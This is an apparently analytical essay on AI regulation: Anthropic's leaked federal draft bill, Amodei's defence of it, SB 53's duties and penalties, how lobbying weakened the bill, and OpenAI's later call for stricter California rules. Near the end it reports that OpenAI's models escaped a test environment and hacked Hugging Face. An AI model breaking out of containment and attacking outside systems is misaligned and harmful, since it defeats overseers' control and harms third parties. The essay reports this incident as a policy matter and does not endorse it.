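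Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and on the risks of AI that does AI research, but he calls it rigid because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, one of its three complaints was that regulators could not update the rules as the technology changed. A year later, its own draft had the same fault and would have prevented the states from making up for it.

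Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that the threshold for catastrophic risk came straight from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place, which is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model.

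Anthropic had a particular reason to fear such powers, because in June 2026 the government had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse a blocking power, but he wants them to be able to stop a model first and then have to justify the decision in court. The disagreement is largely about whether a suspect model stays available while the court is deciding, and the draft favored developers by keeping it available.

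Any regulatory capture here differed from the kind Sacks described, because the draft would have spared Anthropic's large competitors the same state laws and given them the same protection in court. The draft would also have produced something like the single national rulebook Sacks wanted. If this was capture, it looks more like Stigler's older theory, in which an industry obtains rules that suit the whole industry, although here one company was asking for them.

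Bullock argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, not by what it says it supports. He was not simply objecting to federal legislation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the Great American AI Act, an earlier version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the best federal framework proposed so far, but he still judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so much state law.

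### Amodei's answer

In his December post, Amodei answered a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. He conceded that the draft was "too broad on preemption" and said the company should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill. He took responsibility for both mistakes. He also said that he had not read the draft and that it was not even meant to open a negotiation. If it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

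In October the company had described the draft differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Mowshowitz thinks a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants, whatever it intended. That seems right, because a congressional office that received the text could not have known that the chief executive had not read it. His absence makes it less likely that the draft was his deliberate plan, but it also suggests that Anthropic took little care over a proposal to override the state laws it had supported.

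Amodei also defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models need not follow a disciplined process and may end up more lenient, while one that has to explain its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible, and a good reason not to assume that the harshest-sounding rule is the strictest. But he gave no examples, and the argument doesn't justify having the court consider only the harm done by blocking.

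He had read the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 in 2024 and concluded that capture was real in some industries, but that critics applied the idea to AI "in basically nonsensical ways". He did not explain why. The idea that a company can gain from rules that cost its rivals more is sensible, but it is doubtful whether the laws Anthropic supported worked that way.

Amodei's account of SB 1047 addressed some safety advocates' accusation that Anthropic had watered that bill down. He wrote that the bill had almost no chance unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of them detested it. He spent hours a day on it for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. The companies still found the amended bill too strict. He said an investor made mafia-style threats against him for not opposing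 it outright. He may have judged the politics correctly, but Newsom vetoed the amended bill anyway, so the episode is not evidence that compromise worked.

This record is hard to read as a campaign against startups, because Anthropic kept supporting laws that fell mainly on companies of its own size, including audits that it would have to undergo. It may have done so partly to look better than OpenAI and Google and partly out of real fear of the technology. We cannot distinguish these motives from its public positions when both would lead it to support the same bill. The federal draft suggests that its motives were not purely selfless, because the legal language Anthropic wrote for its own ideas gave developers rather generous protection from the government.

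Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five things in the coming legislative sessions: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, government power to hold back unsafe models, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that federal law should mostly set a floor, which would leave states free to be stricter. This departs from the uniform national approach he had preferred in October 2025, and Anthropic would still have to comply with differing state laws.

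The waiting periods would hurt Anthropic the most, because it relies heavily on Claude for its own research. Even these could serve its interests, since a delay that applies equally to everyone also slows the companies trying to catch up. But few companies seeking a commercial advantage would start by slowing their own research. By Bullock's standard, the promise will count once Anthropic backs a bill that includes the waiting periods.

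## Whom the law burdens and who shaped its text

Parts of Sacks's accusation do not depend on Anthropic's motives. He said that state AI laws were damaging startups and that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for them. The text of SB 53 shows what the law requires of different kinds of companies, and the Legislature's papers show much about who wanted to strengthen or weaken it.

### A startup, a small developer and a large one

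A startup that sells a legal research tool built on Claude has no duties under SB 53 because it trains no large model. It also seems to have none if it downloads and fine-tunes somebody else's open model, even if the original developer used more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the startup has not.

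Now take a company with $80 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations. This would be an unusual company. Supporters of the bill told the California Legislature that developers on this scale were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so this one would be spending several years' revenue, presumably its investors' money. Its duties are these:

- publish a page of basic product facts when it releases the model;
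- report critical safety incidents;
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk;
- let its safety staff report dangers without gagging or punishing them, and remind them of this right, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year.

The civil penalty does not apply to this company, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue it and may recover legal fees.

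A developer with $5 billion in revenue has all of these duties and those that SB 53 reserves for large developers. It must have a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and give the state confidential summaries about the models it uses internally. It also needs an anonymous channel for safety staff, with monthly updates to anyone who uses it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. A large company cannot escape these duties by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary, because the revenue test counts every business under common control.

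The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.02% of this developer's annual revenue. Violations can add up, but 50 maximum fines would total 1% of that revenue.

The trade associations' letter of opposition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it, gives no estimate of what compliance would cost, and the committee did not offer one either. As a rough guess, suppose a large developer needed ten employees to carry out its duties under the law, at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. That would be 0.08% of revenue for the $5 billion developer and 0.8% for a company at the $500 million line. Relative to revenue, the burden would be ten times heavier for the smaller company, as the theory of raising rivals' costs requires. But 0.8% of revenue is unlikely to decide who can compete in a business where training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The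 actual cost would have to be several times higher than this guess to matter much.

The law also includes a measure that could help smaller developers. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that startups and academics could use. According to Lawfare, a few rich firms control access to large-scale computing, which keeps others out of frontier development. A public cluster would lower that barrier, but the law calls only for a plan, and even the plan depends on funding from the Legislature.

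SB 53 puts almost no burden on startups, but its text gives some support to Sacks's fear of later laws. In the opening findings, the Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

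The statute counts the computing power used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and any other material modification by the developer. The law firm Orrick reads the rule this way in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the total "cumulative" in *California's SB 53*. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, although neither stage would have reached the threshold alone. That total carries over to any update built on the model, but the count for a new model trained from scratch starts at zero. The statute does not mention computing used for failed experiments or for running one model to write training data for another.

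If Kaplan counted in the same way, most of the year's Claude models fell outside the law's duties for individual models, so Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them, apply its framework to them or report incidents involving them. The law does encourage developers to report such incidents voluntarily. Anthropic itself could still have been a frontier developer, because a company becomes one when it begins training a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote only that most of the year's models were below it.

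The whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law. They are in a separate code, the Labor Code, and refer to foundation models, a category with no computing threshold. A member of Anthropic's safety staff who warns of a catastrophic risk from a smaller Claude model therefore has the same protection as one who warns about the largest.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told the Legislature that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard" and warned that without a law, developers would be tempted to cut back their safety work. That temptation remains for models below the threshold, and anything Anthropic publishes about them under its own policies is still voluntary.

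The threshold's effect on competition depends on how much computing Anthropic's rivals use, which they rarely disclose. A rival that needs more computing to reach the same level of ability will have more of its models covered. A company that never uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is not covered, even with $5 billion in revenue. If Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other large developers do, the law burdens it less than them. That would be roughly the kind of advantage Sacks alleged, though over OpenAI or Google rather than startups. But Anthropic does not seem to have wanted to keep it. Anthropic raised the problem of powerful models below the threshold when it endorsed the bill, and the federal draft it circulated in 2026 set the threshold at 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

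The committee had already noted in its September 2025 analysis that as training became more efficient, a developer might need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and under the law it must aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. Training compute does not meet that aim well if outsiders have typically misjudged how much was used for Claude.

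### How the bill became weaker

The bill that Anthropic endorsed on 8 September 2025 was a good deal weaker than the one the Assembly committee had first passed, by 10 votes to none. The committee listed the changes when the bill came back to it on 11 September, and gave the reason as "to address opposition concerns". These were the most important:

| Provision | When the committee first passed the bill | On 11 September 2025 |
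|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

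Losing the audits probably matters most. Without them, the state depends largely on what developers choose to write about themselves. The committee pointed out that the audits had been consistent with the emphasis Newsom's own working group put on independent evaluation. It also noted that unless the law covered contractors, it would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers often hire outsiders for this work, and those outsiders may see problems that employees miss.

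Most of these changes eased the burden on every large developer, including Anthropic, but the higher revenue threshold helped only those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have preferred the old figure. The big trade associations do not seem to have wanted the change either, since they quoted the working group's advice against tests based on a developer's size in their letter. The committee did not record who proposed the new figure.

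Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. In California, sponsors work with a bill's author to develop and promote it. The list of supporters has more than fifty entries, including the state's federation of labour unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. It also includes a few small AI companies, such as Elicit, which makes a research assistant. Anthropic is the only large model developer on the list.

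The opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association. The Insights Association, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. In their joint letter, the trade associations nonetheless thanked Wiener for amendments that had made "meaningful improvements". Given that response, it is reasonable to think that the industry's lobbying contributed to the amendments.

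Journalists drew the same conclusion. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied. In December, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) added that late amendments had narrowed who could claim protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Transformer had called SB 53 "watered-down" before the September amendments, but it was comparing the bill with SB 1047.

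### Amodei's account of the drafting

Some people had reason to suspect that Anthropic was behind the cuts. In August 2024, Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that legislators had amended SB 1047 after suggestions from Anthropic, and that the amended bill had "a little less teeth".

Amodei says the opposite happened with SB 53. In his post of December 2026, which 凤凰网 translated, he wrote that Anthropic had prepared an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. He said the bill's author then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would not oppose it. He added that Anthropic had made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a start.

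This is one party's account, written more than a year later in reply to a critic. Amodei did not name the other company or quote from the draft. The documents fit his account, since legislators did soften the bill to meet objections, and neither OpenAI nor Meta is on the committee's list of registered opponents. But the documents would look much the same if Anthropic had privately welcomed the cuts. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, traces the main provisions to Newsom's working group. Anthropic could still have drafted language to carry out the group's recommendations.

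The endorsement, written at the time, gives Amodei's account some support. In it, Anthropic asked that regulators be able to update the rules, a kind of power the Legislature had just taken from the Attorney General. But the company did not ask for the audits, the larger fine or the protection of contractors to be restored. It may have thought, three days after the amendments, that it could not get them back. Publishing the earlier draft would show whether it had ever asked for them.

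If Amodei's account is true, Anthropic helped write a law that governs it, which is closer to what people usually fear from regulatory capture than endorsing a finished bill. But Anthropic would also have wanted a stricter law than it got. The unnamed company whose neutrality Wiener needed and the trade associations would have had more influence on the final text. Their influence made the law less burdensome for the largest developers, whereas Sacks was complaining about laws that were too burdensome.

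### Anthropic's share of the state bills

Most of the state AI bills that Sacks counted in 2025 were not about catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's agenda had been similarly mixed in 2024. According to Consumer Watchdog, legislators there were working on bills about discriminatory algorithms and data from self-driving cars in the same week as the amendments to SB 1047.

Anthropic publicly endorsed one of the thousand or so bills of 2025, SB 53. Even if it had quietly supported a dozen more, it would have backed little over 1% of them. The timing also contradicts Sacks's claim. Most state legislatures had finished their 2025 sessions before Anthropic endorsed anything in California, so the endorsement cannot explain the bills they considered.

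It isn't clear that SB 53 needed Anthropic's support to get as far as it did. The Senate passed an early version 37–0, before Wiener added the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, and the Assembly committee then passed the expanded bill with no votes against it. Anthropic's support may have mattered more at the end, when Newsom had to decide whether to sign a bill that much of the industry disliked. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and it probably helped that one of the largest developers said it could accept this one.

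Counting bills could understate Anthropic's importance, because one influential law may matter more than hundreds of bills that never pass. By 2026 the company was pushing for stricter frontier laws in several states. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the Massachusetts proposal would have independent evaluators assess the largest developers' models every four months. Sacks could have made a good case that Anthropic was the most important corporate supporter of state laws on catastrophic AI risk. But those laws apply mainly to companies like Anthropic, and they are only a small part of the "regulatory frenzy" he said was hurting startups.

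### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company had lobbied against the law in 2025 but now wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

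The episode exposed a gap in SB 53. The law does not require companies to report an escape of this kind as a loss of control unless someone is injured or killed. The earlier version of the bill had covered more incidents that caused no harm. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors embedded in AI companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Legislators had cut compulsory outside checks from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents, but the checks were under discussion again within about a year.

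OpenAI's request drew the same accusation that Anthropic had faced. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to spend much more on staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter to Newsom, when it wanted fewer state rules. Kimura also said the protections might be necessary even if they favoured established companies.

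His argument is stronger here than against SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents. Much would depend on which developers had to do the monitoring. If California limited the duty to large frontier developers, a small competitor would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million. If the duty applied to every frontier developer, the company with $80 million in revenue would have to pay for engineers and computing power. At present, it mainly has to publish a page of product facts and report serious incidents.
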